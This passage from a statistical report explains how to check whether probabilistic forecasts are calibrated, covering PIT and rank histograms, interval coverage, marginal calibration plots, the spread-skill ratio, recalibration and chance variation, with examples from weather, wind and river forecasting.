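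Plotting the observed frequency minus the nominal level, instead of the raw curve, helps most near the ends of the scale. If 3% of outcomes fall at or below the forecast 0.01-quantile, extreme low outcomes are three times as common as the forecasts implied, but the gap on the raw curve is tiny. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) plot the difference for this reason in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, and find that it uses the plotting area better and makes values near the ends easier to assess, especially in large samples. Magnifying the vertical axis also magnifies chance variation, so the difference plot needs a confidence band more than the raw curve does.

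### The PIT histogram

A histogram of the PIT values should be roughly flat if the forecasts are calibrated. With five equal bins, the ten values above give counts of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4, whereas calibrated forecasts would give about 2 in each. The share of values in a bin from a to b equals the calibration curve's rise from a to b, so the height of the histogram corresponds to the slope of the curve.

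Gneiting and colleagues consider the curve adequate when the sample is small and the departures are large, but prefer the histogram when the sample is large and the departures are small. They recommend 10 or 20 bins. *TORNADO* (2026), which tested machine-learning methods that forecast simulated fluid flows, uses histograms because its calibration error does not show whether an ensemble is over-dispersed or under-dispersed. Two of the methods had similar calibration errors, but one had a bell-shaped histogram and the other a U-shaped one.

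The histogram doesn't show where each value falls within its bin, which matters most in the tails. With 20 bins, PIT values of 0.96 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin, although the second means the forecast gave only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outcome that high. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* therefore recommends converting PIT values to a normal scale if the tails matter, where these two values become 1.75 and 3.72 standard deviations. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) describes a similar conversion for peak winds, usually to the Gumbel distribution, that emphasises the upper tail.

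### The rank histogram

For an ensemble, one can count ranks instead of using the distribution function. The rank histogram plots how often the outcome falls in each of the M + 1 possible positions among the M sorted members. These positions are equally likely if the ensemble is reliable, so the histogram should be flat. However, *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* shows that an unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat histogram.

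The rank histogram is the PIT histogram of a raw ensemble, and it requires no assumption about the distribution between or beyond the members. But with M members it can't resolve probabilities finer than 1/(M + 1), and an outcome just above the highest member gets the same rank as one far above it. With 50 members and 100 cases, each of the 51 bins holds only about two outcomes on average, so merging adjacent ranks in threes, which gives 17 bins, makes the pattern easier to judge.

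Computing PIT values from the ensemble's step function introduces a small error that the rank histogram avoids. With ten members, the PIT value can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In a perfect ensemble these eleven values are equally likely, and six of them are at or below 0.5, so the observed frequency at level 0.5 is 6/11, or 54.5%. Counting how often the outcome is at or below the fifth member, which is the step function's 0.5-quantile, gives the 45.5% found in the previous section. The two counts would be identical if F were continuous and strictly increasing.

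The same error appeared in the PIT histogram that scores produced for 100-member ensembles drawn from the correct distribution. The first of the 20 bins was slightly too high because it includes both of its endpoints and so covers six of the 101 possible PIT values, while every other bin covers five. Changing which endpoints count moves the excess to the last bin. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) explains more generally that the uniformity result applies to the exact F, while a finite sample gives only an estimate of F.

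### Quantile coverage

If forecasts consist of quantiles, calibration can be checked by counting how often the outcome is at or below each one. *Probabilistic load forecasting with Reservoir Computing* (Guerra, Scardapane and Bianchi, 2023) does this for forecasts of electricity demand in Rome and Spain. For each chosen level, it computes the share of time steps at which the outcome was at or below the forecast quantile. When the forecast CDF F is continuous and strictly increasing, the outcome is at or below the p-quantile exactly when the PIT value is at or below p, so these shares give the calibration curve at the chosen levels. The method does not measure calibration between those levels or beyond the outermost ones.

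### Interval coverage

Forecasters often report the share of outcomes that fall inside a central interval. The central interval with nominal coverage λ runs from the (1 − λ)/2 quantile to the (1 + λ)/2 quantile, so the 80% interval runs from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile. Its observed coverage is the calibration curve's value at the upper level minus its value at the lower level. In the ten-case example, the 80% interval contains 0.7 − 0.2 = 50% of the outcomes, and the 50% interval contains 0.6 − 0.3 = 30%.

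Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives a neat way to compute every interval at once. Fold each PIT value u around the midpoint of the scale:

v = |2u − 1|

Folding maps the median to 0 and both ends of the scale to 1. The outcome lies in the central interval with nominal coverage λ exactly when its folded value v is at most λ, so the observed coverage at every λ is the share of folded values at or below λ.

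Folding discards whether the outcome fell above or below the forecast median, since PIT values of 0.03 and 0.97 both become 0.94. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) warns that an interval can therefore seem perfectly reliable when both ends are biased in the same direction. If 2% of outcomes fall below an 80% interval and 18% fall above it, the coverage is exactly 80%, but the residuals at levels 0.1 and 0.9 are both −0.08.

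This can happen at every level simultaneously. Suppose the observed frequency at each level p is p², so only 25% of outcomes are at or below the forecast median. The forecasts are badly biased towards low values. But the coverage of the central interval is

((1 + λ)/2)² − ((1 − λ)/2)² = λ

so every central interval has exactly the right coverage.

Valentin considers this insensitivity to bias an advantage in safety work, where the main danger is overconfidence. Valentin also argues that bias doesn't push folded values towards 1, which is true in the p² example but not in general. If a normal forecast has the right width but is centred one standard deviation too high, its 95% interval contains only 83% of the outcomes. Interval coverage can therefore miss a bias or make it look like overconfidence, and the calibration curve is needed to tell the two apart.

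A forecast can be poorly calibrated even when one of its intervals has close to the right coverage. Guerra and colleagues recalibrated a model they had fitted by variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method. On the Rome data, recalibration barely changed the coverage of the model's 95% interval, from 96.7% to 96.1%, but it reduced the calibration error, the sum of squared residuals over many quantile levels, from 0.568 to 0.017. Guerra and colleagues call the coverage figure redundant if the quantile frequencies are known, and their results show that it can't replace those frequencies.

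All of these views also discard the order of the cases. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the American Pacific Northwest. One simple method, which started from the latest observed speed and added recent errors, had a PIT histogram that looked uniform, but its PIT values were correlated with those two hours earlier, which shouldn't happen with ideal two-hour forecasts. This correlation can be seen only in a plot that keeps the values in time order.

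### The marginal calibration plot

PIT values show where outcomes fell relative to their forecasts, but they no longer show the outcomes in degrees or metres per second. Gneiting and colleagues proposed a second pooled check that keeps the original scale. For each value y, it computes

D(y) = average of F(y) over all forecasts − share of outcomes at or below y

A plot of D against y is a marginal calibration plot. If the average forecast probability of a temperature at or below 25 °C is 92%, but 95% of observed temperatures are at or below 25 °C, then D(25) = 0.92 − 0.95 = −0.03. The forecasts gave temperatures above 25 °C an average probability of 8%, but these occurred only 5% of the time. If the forecasts are marginally calibrated, D stays close to zero for every y, because the long-run distribution of forecast temperatures matches that of observed temperatures.

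At Stateline, the curves in the marginal plot departed from zero for all three forecasting methods, particularly at low wind speeds. The forecast distributions put some probability on a speed of exactly zero, but hourly average speeds below 1 m/s almost never occurred. The best of the three methods had this fault even though its PIT histogram looked uniform and its 50% and 90% intervals contained 51.2% and 88.4% of the outcomes. It used normal distributions with any negative speeds moved to zero. Replacing these with truncated normal distributions, a change prompted by the plot, gave small but consistent improvements.

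The marginal plot ignores which forecast goes with which outcome. If one shuffled the outcomes among the days at random, D would not change at all, although the PIT values would. The two checks therefore catch different failures, as simulated forecasters show. The table uses the simulated days from the first section, each with its own mean μ and an outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1:

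| Forecast issued each day | Calibration curve | Marginal calibration plot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: normal, mean μ, variance 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Long-run: normal, mean 0, variance 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Constant bias: normal, mean μ + 1, variance 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Wrong sign: normal, mean −μ, variance 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Unfocused: half correct, half shifted up or down by 1 at random | Passes | Fails |

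The wrong-sign forecaster predicts cold on warm days and vice versa. Over the whole period the forecasts have the same distribution as the outcomes, so the marginal plot is flat. But about 28% of outcomes, instead of 10%, fall at or below the forecast 0.1-quantile.

The unfocused forecaster adds a second peak to the forecast, one unit above the correct peak on some days and one unit below it on others. These errors cancel in the PIT values. Suppose the p-quantile is x above μ on the days with an upward shift. On the other days it is x − 1 above μ, because the whole forecast is one unit lower. The true chances of an outcome at or below these two points are Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), and their average is p by the definition of the forecast. The extra spread shows up in the marginal plot, where the average forecast probability of an outcome at or below −1.41 is 18.7%, but such outcomes occur 15.9% of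 the time.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) confirms that neither check implies the other. This matters when forecasters adjust an ensemble until its rank histogram is flat. In one example in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025), such an adjustment made the spread equal to the error and flattened the rank histogram, but also increased an existing error in the variance of the forecast climate. A marginal plot could have revealed this error.

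### Swapped axes and opposite signs

Papers differ in which axis they use for the nominal level, so the same fault can appear above the diagonal in one plot and below it in another. The calibration curve in this section has the nominal level on the horizontal axis. Outcome-Conditional Recalibration swaps the axes, plotting the sorted PIT values vertically against 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the ten-case example, the seventh-smallest PIT value is 0.85, so the calibration curve passes through (0.85, 0.7), below the diagonal, and the swapped plot has a point at (0.7, 0.85), above it.

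The sign convention also varies. Säilynoja and colleagues subtract the nominal level from the observed frequency, as the residuals here do. Valentin subtracts the observed coverage from the nominal level in the one-sided test, so that overconfidence is positive. Guerra and colleagues also subtract observed from nominal, but they square the difference, so its sign has no effect. The marginal calibration plot subtracts the observed frequency from the forecast probability, the opposite of the residual plot.

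The name "reliability diagram" can also mislead. In this report it means a plot for one yes-or-no event, but *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts* uses it for quantile coverage and *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) for interval coverage. A curve above the line in an interval-coverage plot means that the intervals are too wide, whereas a point above the line in a calibration curve means that too many outcomes fell at or below that quantile, which at low levels may mean that the forecasts are too narrow.

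## How do forecasts that are too narrow, too wide or biased show up?

Errors in the width, centre and shape of forecast distributions each change the calibration curve in a different way. A simple model gives the patterns exactly. Suppose every outcome is drawn from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The forecasts are correct when s = 1, too narrow when s is smaller and too wide when s is larger.

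### Wrong spread

The forecast distribution function is F(y) = Φ(y/s), so the forecast p-quantile is s·Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of N(0, 1), which is 1.28 for p = 0.9. Since the outcomes follow Φ, the share of them at or below the forecast p-quantile is

observed frequency = Φ(s·Φ⁻¹(p))

The formula also holds if each day has its own correct normal distribution, provided the forecast always has the right centre and s times the right standard deviation. The table shows the results for half and double the right spread:

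| Nominal level | Observed, s = 1/2 | Residual | Observed, s = 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.261 | +0.161 | 0.005 | −0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.368 | +0.118 | 0.089 | −0.161 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.632 | −0.118 | 0.911 | +0.161 |
| 0.9 | 0.739 | −0.161 | 0.995 | +0.095 |

If the forecasts are too narrow, the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles lie too close to the centre, so 26% of outcomes fall at or below the 0.1-quantile instead of 10%, and only 74% fall at or below the 0.9-quantile instead of 90%. Forecasts that are too narrow therefore have positive residuals at low levels and negative residuals at high levels, and forecasts that are too wide have the reverse. The upper half is easy to misread, because a negative residual at level 0.9 means that too many outcomes were above the quantile.

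The curves for s and 1/s are mirror images in the 1:1 line, so the largest residual is 0.161 whether the forecast spread is half or double the right value. It occurs near levels 0.09 and 0.91 when the spread is half the right value, and near 0.25 and 0.75 when it is double. Excess spread is hard to see at extreme levels because the residual at level 0.01 can't be lower than −0.01, however wide the forecasts are.

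The forecast 80% interval contains 0.739 − 0.261 = 48% of outcomes when the spread is half what it should be, and 99% when it is double. The 50% interval contains 26% and 82%. In one of the simulated examples in Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, the forecasts have three quarters of the right spread, and by the same formula their 80% interval contains 66% of outcomes.

The PIT histogram is U-shaped when forecasts are too narrow and dome-shaped when they are too wide. With ten bins and half the right spread, each outermost bin contains 26% of the PIT values and each of the two middle bins contains 5%. With double the right spread, the outermost bins contain 0.5% each and the middle ones 19%. The scores library also calculates the variance of the PIT values, which is 1/12 (0.083) for calibrated forecasts, 0.148 for half the right spread and 0.032 for double.

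Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, found under-dispersed forecasts of a flood on the Tanaro river in north-west Italy. Their ensemble came from a single regression method run with 100 sets of parameters, so its spread reflected only the disagreement among those sets. The calibration curve was steep at both ends, showing that the forecasts were far too narrow. After they added resampled regression errors to each member, the curve stayed within the range expected from chance, and the CRPS fell from 8.8 to 7.7 cubic metres per second one hour ahead and from 25.8 to 23.6 six hours ahead.

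### Bias

Now suppose the forecasts have the right width but are centred too high by b, so that the forecaster issues N(b, 1). Every forecast quantile is then too high by b, and

observed frequency = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + b)

For b = 0.5 the observed frequencies at the five levels are 0.217, 0.431, 0.691, 0.880 and 0.963. The forecast quantiles are too high, so more outcomes than expected fall at or below them, and the curve is above the 1:1 line everywhere. The residual has a single hump, which peaks at +0.197 at level 0.40. Forecasts that are too low give a curve below the line. Laio and Tamea saw a mild case of this in the improved river forecasts six hours ahead.

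The PIT histogram slopes. With b = 0.5, the lowest tenth of the scale contains 22% of the PIT values and the highest tenth contains 4%. The average PIT value is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

A biased ensemble can look too narrow if one counts only how many outcomes fall outside the range of its members. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tested a machine-learning ensemble for which about 4% of outcomes should fall outside the range, 2% at each end. For the height of the 500 hPa surface one day ahead, 3.6% of outcomes were above all the members and 1.7% were below them. The total of 5.3% is too high, but the paper attributes the excess to an ensemble mean that was too low, because too little spread would have raised both percentages and only the upper one was above 2%.

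### Bias and wrong spread together

With both errors the forecast is N(b, s²), and the two formulas combine:

observed frequency = Φ(b + s·Φ⁻¹(p))

The table gives the residuals for forecasts that are 0.5 too high, with three different spreads:

| Nominal level | Right spread | Half the right spread | Double the right spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.117 | +0.344 | −0.080 |
| 0.25 | +0.181 | +0.315 | −0.052 |
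| 0.5 | +0.191 | +0.191 | +0.191 |
| 0.75 | +0.130 | +0.049 | +0.218 |
| 0.9 | +0.063 | −0.027 | +0.099 |

At level 0.5 the residual is the same in all three columns, because the spread has no effect on the median of a normal forecast. A non-zero residual there points to a bias or skewness. When the spread is wrong, the curve still crosses the 1:1 line, but at level 0.84 for half the right spread and 0.31 for double, instead of at 0.5. In the narrow case the residuals are positive at all levels up to 0.75, so someone who looked only at those levels might not notice that the spread is too small.

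Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the formula separates the two errors:

Φ⁻¹(observed frequency) = b + s·Φ⁻¹(p)

This is a straight line with intercept b and slope s, so two observed frequencies are enough to estimate both. In the narrow and biased case, the observed frequencies at levels 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.444 and 0.873, which Φ⁻¹ converts to −0.141 and 1.141. Their average is 0.5, which is the bias b. Their difference is 1.282, compared with 2.563 for the same two levels under a correct forecast. Dividing the first difference by the second gives s = 0.5, the ratio of the forecast spread to the right spread. The bias is in units of the standard deviation of the outcomes around the correct centre, so when that standard deviation is 2 °C, b = 0.5 means 1 °C.

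If the points don't lie on a straight line, no single combination of bias and spread explains the errors, and the shape of the forecast distributions may be wrong.

### Wrong tails and skewness

Forecasts can have the right mean and standard deviation but the wrong shape. The next table gives residuals for two such cases, both with the forecast N(0, 1). In the first, the outcomes follow a Student t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1, which has heavier tails than the normal. In the second, they follow an exponential distribution shifted to mean 0, which is strongly skewed to the right.

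| Nominal level | Heavy-tailed outcomes | Skewed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.005 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | −0.028 | −0.100 |
| 0.25 | −0.053 | +0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.132 |
| 0.75 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| 0.9 | +0.028 | −0.002 |
| 0.99 | −0.005 | −0.026 |

When outcomes have heavier tails than the forecasts, the curve makes the forecasts look too wide at most levels and too narrow only near the two ends. The change happens near levels 0.025 and 0.975, so the forecast 95% interval contains 95% of the outcomes, although the 50% interval contains 61%. Outcomes at or below the 0.001-quantile occur six times as often as the forecasts imply. A PIT histogram with 20 bins would hide this excess of extreme outcomes, because each outer bin would contain only 4% of the values instead of 5%, and the whole histogram would look like a dome. A forecaster who responded by narrowing the distributions would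 understate the probability of extreme outcomes even more.

Stronger errors of this type are visible with 20 bins. Nipen and Stull fitted normal distributions to a 14-member ensemble's forecasts of the total water vapour above a point in Canada's Northwest Territories. The PIT histogram had too many values at both extremes and in the middle. They concluded that a normal distribution, with its single spread parameter, could not match outcomes that had a taller peak and thicker tails.

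With skewed outcomes, the residuals are negative at both ends and positive in between. The residual at level 0.5 is +0.132 even though the forecast mean is correct, because 63% of the outcomes are below the mean. The forecasts also give a 16% chance to values below −1, which can't occur.

A real forecast can have all of these errors at once. In another of Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's examples, the outcomes are normally distributed and the forecast is an extreme-value distribution with a light left tail and a heavy right tail. By the same calculation, 25% of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and almost none in the highest tenth. All five residuals are positive, as with a simple bias, but the largest is at level 0.75 rather than near the middle.

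### The spread-skill ratio

Ensemble forecasters often check the width of their forecasts without using PIT values, by comparing the typical spread with the typical error of the ensemble mean. The spread-skill ratio is

√((M + 1)/M) × (root of the average ensemble variance) / (root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean)

for an ensemble of M members, where the variance of each ensemble is calculated with M − 1 in the denominator. A ratio below 1 suggests under-dispersion and a ratio above 1 suggests over-dispersion.

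The first factor corrects for the ensemble's finite size. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², the ensemble variance is σ² on average. The ensemble mean varies around the true mean with variance σ²/M, and the outcome varies around it with variance σ², so the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is (1 + 1/M)σ². Without the correction, a perfect ensemble would have a ratio of 0.95 with ten members and 0.99 with 50. Dividing by M instead of M − 1 when calculating the variance lowers these to 0.90 and 0.98. Leutbecher advises applying the corrections for ensembles of about 20 members or fewer. Once he allowed for ensemble size, the under-dispersion of the European ten-member ensemble late in the forecast in 2002 was fairly moderate.

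The denominator also includes observation error, so *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* subtracts the variance of that error from the mean squared error before comparing the result with the spread.

The ratio and the PIT-based plots often agree. In *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025), a machine-learning weather ensemble had ratios below 1 and U-shaped rank histograms at short lead times. The ratios approached 1 by days 5 to 10, and the histograms became nearly flat by days 10 to 15.

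The two checks can disagree because the ratio compares only variances and squared errors. In the normal model, with a large ensemble, it equals

s / √(1 + b²)

Forecasts with the right spread and a bias of b = 0.5 therefore have a ratio of 0.89 and look too narrow. Increasing the spread by 12% raises the ratio to 1, and the forecast 80% interval then contains 80% of the outcomes. But the residuals still show the bias: they are +0.075, +0.191 and +0.073 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

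The misdiagnosis paper simulates a similar case with 50 ensemble members and 100,000 forecasts. The ensemble mean was too low, and the spread was too wide by just enough to make spread and error match, but the rank histogram was both sloped and dome-shaped. Removing the mean bias at each location before comparing spread with error reveals the over-dispersion. Other errors can offset each other so that both the spread-error ratio and the rank histogram look correct.

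The ratio can also be 1 when the forecasts have the wrong shape. This happens with both the heavy-tailed and the skewed outcomes above, because the forecasts have the right mean and variance.

Rare, large errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the forecast N(0, 1) is correct in 99% of cases, but in the remaining 1% the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10. The mean squared error is then 1.99 and the ratio is 0.71, which suggests the spread should be about 40% larger. The calibration curve barely changes, with a residual of +0.0035 at level 0.1, because it counts each outcome once however far it is from the forecast. Widening every forecast by 40% would make the 99% that were correct too wide.

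A single ratio also averages over cases that may have opposite errors. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a machine-learning weather model, had ratios near 1 in tests on 2020, but its ensemble was over-dispersed at first and under-dispersed from about one to eight days ahead. Leutbecher looked for such differences among forecasts with the same lead time by sorting forecasts of 500 hPa height in the winter of 2008–09 into 20 equal groups by spread. One day ahead, the European, British and American ensembles had too much variance in the groups with large spread and too little in those with small spread. The Canadian ensemble had the most reliable spread, but also the largest errors in its mean.

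*TORNADO* reports the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio, so lower is always better. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 then get the same score, and only the ratio shows which way the forecasts are wrong.

### Using the curve to correct forecasts

If the same errors persist, the calibration curve of past forecasts can correct future ones. Nipen and Stull give a simple example. If 30% of past PIT values were below 0.25, the forecaster should relabel a future forecast probability of 25% as 30%. In general, writing G(p) for the observed frequency at level p, the corrected distribution function is

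F_corrected(y) = G(F(y))

In the normal model, this correction repairs the forecast completely. Since F(y) = Φ((y − b)/s) and G(p) = Φ(b + s·Φ⁻¹(p)), G(F(y)) = Φ(y), which is the correct distribution. The correction multiplies the forecast density at each value by the slope of the calibration curve at that value's nominal level. If the forecast has half the right spread, the correction halves the density in the middle and raises it in the tails.

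The correction also improves the ignorance score, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. In the normal model, the average improvement is 1.16 bits when the forecast has half the right spread and 0.46 bits when it has double. Forecasts that are too narrow score worse before correction because some outcomes fall where the forecast density is almost zero.

Nipen and Stull tested the method on 48-hour forecasts of five weather variables at 1,225 points centred on North America. For each point and day, they built G from the previous 365 days of PIT values and smoothed it, because two PIT values close together would otherwise produce a spike in the corrected density. They measured miscalibration by the standard deviation of the frequencies in a 20-bin PIT histogram. For the normal distributions fitted at the Northwest Territories point, the correction reduced this from 0.0156 to 0.0071,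 close to the 0.0068 expected by chance from perfectly calibrated forecasts.

The correction made the ignorance score slightly worse where the forecasts were already nearly calibrated, because G then mostly reflected random variation in the past year's outcomes. Nipen and Stull recommend not correcting such forecasts.

Mapping probabilities cannot recover information that the forecast lacks. If a forecast has half the right spread, the corrected 0.9-quantile is the original 0.995-quantile, but the highest of 50 members is at about the 0.98 level. The corrected value therefore depends on the tail the forecaster assumed beyond the ensemble. If the forecaster used the step function, F = 1 for every value above the highest member, and the correction leaves it at 1.

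Relabelling also keeps the detailed shape of each forecast. In Nipen and Stull's interpolated ensembles, the spikes of density between close members remained after the correction, and the forecasts still had worse ignorance scores than the fitted normal distributions. Relabelling doesn't change a climatological forecast, because its curve already follows the 1:1 line.

A single curve for all cases can also correct only the errors that those cases share. Suppose the forecast spread is half what it should be on half of the days and double what it should be on the others. The pooled observed frequency at level 0.1 is then 0.133, so the correction changes the forecasts only slightly, and they remain much too narrow on some days and much too wide on others.

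Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, use a separate curve for each forecast situation. They prove that if the forecast's cumulative distribution F is continuous and strictly increasing, applying a situation's curve to F gives the correct distribution for that situation. The error in any corrected probability, such as the chance that a storm's winds will not exceed 63 knots, then equals the error in the estimated curve at the original forecast probability.

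Estimating so many curves is difficult because few past cases resemble any one situation, especially for extreme events. Cucuzzella and colleagues describe each curve with a few parameters and use machine learning to predict them from the conditions at the time. They applied this to the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity, starting from a normal distribution with a fixed variance. The shape of each estimated curve shows whether that distribution is biased, too narrow, too wide or skewed for a given storm.

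## How large must a residual be before it means anything?

The residuals in the previous section came from exact formulas, which describe an unlimited number of cases. Real checks use a limited number, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts have non-zero residuals. Before attributing a residual to bias or a wrong spread, a forecaster needs to know how large it would be from chance alone.

### Chance variation at one level

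Suppose the forecasts are calibrated and the n cases are independent. Each PIT value then has probability p of falling at or below level p, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The observed frequency equals p on average, and

variance of the observed frequency = p(1 − p)/n

The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of this variance, in percentage points:

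| Cases | Level 0.01 | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Halving the chance variation in an observed frequency takes four times as many cases. The variation is smallest near the ends of the scale, but near 0 it is large compared with the nominal level. With 100 cases, the standard deviation at level 0.01 is about one percentage point, as large as the level itself.

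With n cases at forecast level p, a residual of size δ is two standard deviations from zero when n = 4p(1 − p)/δ². A residual of two percentage points therefore requires 2,500 cases at level 0.5 and 900 at level 0.1. With that many cases, a forecaster using this threshold would still miss a true error of two points about half the time, because chance makes the observed residual smaller than the true error about as often as larger. Detecting the error four times in five takes about twice as many cases.

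The ten-case example from the section on comparing forecasts with outcomes is far below these numbers. The last column below gives the probability that calibrated forecasts would produce a count at least as far from the expected one, in the same direction:

| Nominal level | Expected count | Actual count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | – |
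| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 7.0% |

The residual of −0.20 at level 0.9 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it first looked. If the forecasts were calibrated, seven or fewer of ten outcomes would fall at or below the 0.9-quantile 7.0% of the time. A normal approximation gives a misleading 1.8% because the binomial distribution is very skewed with so few cases. The 7.0% also overstates the evidence, since it is the smallest of several probabilities. If 70 of 100 outcomes fell at or below the 0.9-quantile, the residual would be the same, but the probability of 70 or fewer would be about one in 40 million.

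### Bands for one level and for the whole curve

If forecasts are calibrated, the observed frequency at any one level falls inside a pointwise 95% band at least 95% of the time, but the whole curve stays inside the band much less often. This is easiest to calculate for a PIT histogram with 20 bins, whose counts are almost independent. If each count has a 5% chance of falling outside its own interval, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

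A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole curve 95% of the time when the forecasts are calibrated. The simplest one comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and has the same width at every level. It extends about 13 points on either side of the 1:1 line for 100 cases and about 41 points for ten cases. The largest gap in the ten-case example was 25 points, and about half of all sets of ten calibrated forecasts would have a gap at least that large.

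Because its width is constant, this band is far too wide in the tails. With 100 cases, a curve can stay inside it even when 12 outcomes fall at or below the 0.01-quantile. If the forecasts were calibrated, the probability of 12 or more such outcomes would be less than one in a billion.

Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, build a band whose width follows the binomial variation at each level. It uses binomial intervals, like a pointwise band, but widens them all until the whole curve stays inside often enough:

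1. Choose a set of levels between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate many samples of n uniform random numbers, which behave like the PIT values of calibrated forecasts.
3. For each sample, calculate the binomial probability of a count at least as extreme as the simulated one, at every level and in both directions. Keep the smallest of these probabilities and double it.
4. Find the value γ that 5% of the doubled probabilities fall below.
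5. At each level, draw the binomial interval that leaves out γ/2 on each side.

They also give a faster method that needs no simulation. It works because, once the number of PIT values at or below one level is known, the counts at lower levels add no information about the counts at higher ones. Because binomial counts are whole numbers, the coverage can't be exactly 95%, but they found errors of less than one percentage point for samples of 50 to 2,000.

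The band also doesn't require choosing bins. In their example, a histogram of 250 values stayed within its pointwise intervals with 20 bins but not with 50, while the curve of the same values stayed inside the simultaneous band. Säilynoja and colleagues later proposed that plotting software should run this test automatically and suggest a different plot when the chosen one fits the data badly.

### Consistency bars and the probability scale

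Reliability diagrams for yes-or-no events need similar bands, but the binomial formula doesn't apply directly because each group of cases can contain several different forecast probabilities. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, instead resample forecasts from the archive, with replacement, and simulate an outcome for each one as if its probability were correct. Repeating this many times shows how much the observed frequencies vary when the forecasts are reliable. The range for each group is drawn on the diagram as a consistency bar.

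Consistency bars show where the points of a reliable forecast would lie, while a confidence interval around the observed frequency shows which true frequencies are plausible.

Bröcker and Smith also plotted their results on a probability scale, and *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this to rank histograms. For each bin, the plot shows the binomial probability of a count no larger than the observed one, so readers can judge the bin without knowing how many cases it contains. The ten-case example has no bins, but the same conversion would put the count at level 0.9 at 0.07 and the count at level 0.1 at 0.93. The vertical axis is stretched near 0 and 1, so 0.01 and 0.001 appear at clearly different heights.

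A chi-squared test checks the whole histogram at once. For each bin, it squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then it sums the results. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the bins, so the test can't distinguish a steady slope from the same deviations scattered at random. Bröcker warns that sloping or U-shaped histograms can therefore pass it. One remedy is to test for particular patterns, such as a slope or a U shape.

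### Why cases are seldom independent

All of these calculations assume independent cases, but the cases in forecast archives are seldom independent. If Monday's forecast for one town is too warm, the forecast for the next town probably is too, and so is Tuesday's. Long lead times add to the problem, because ten-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share nine days, and an unforeseen storm during those days can spoil both.

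Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, show that correlation over time affects only the sampling variability. The curve of a calibrated forecast therefore deviates further from the 1:1 line than the binomial formula implies.

Bröcker (2018) shows in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* that if an ensemble is reliable in the strict sense, only ranks less than one lead time apart can be related. Strict reliability requires the outcome's rank to be uniformly distributed whatever was known when the forecast was issued, including earlier ranks. With a lead time of L steps, ranks at least L steps apart are therefore independent. For forecasts one step ahead, all the ranks are independent and the ordinary chi-squared test is valid.

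He tested a seven-member ensemble that was reliable by construction, using 100 cases from a simulated series in which each value was 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise. At a lead time of ten steps, the ordinary chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.0019. The p-value is meant to be the probability that a reliable ensemble would produce a histogram at least as uneven, so the test would have wrongly rejected this one. When he estimated and allowed for the correlations between ranks up to nine steps apart, the p-value rose to 0.72. The correction made little difference in a second experiment, with a simulated fluid, so the size of the effect has to be estimated for each dataset.

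The limit of L steps doesn't apply to forecasts that are calibrated only on average. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, give an example from the Horns Rev wind farm off Denmark. They used the distribution of wind speeds over almost 1,000 hours as the forecast for each of those hours. The calibration curve was exactly on the diagonal by construction, but the PIT values were positively correlated up to 24 hours apart, because windy hours cluster together.

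### The effective sample size

For each case, record a 1 if the outcome was at or below the p-quantile and a 0 if it wasn't. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the correlations between these records one step apart, two steps apart and so on, then for a long series

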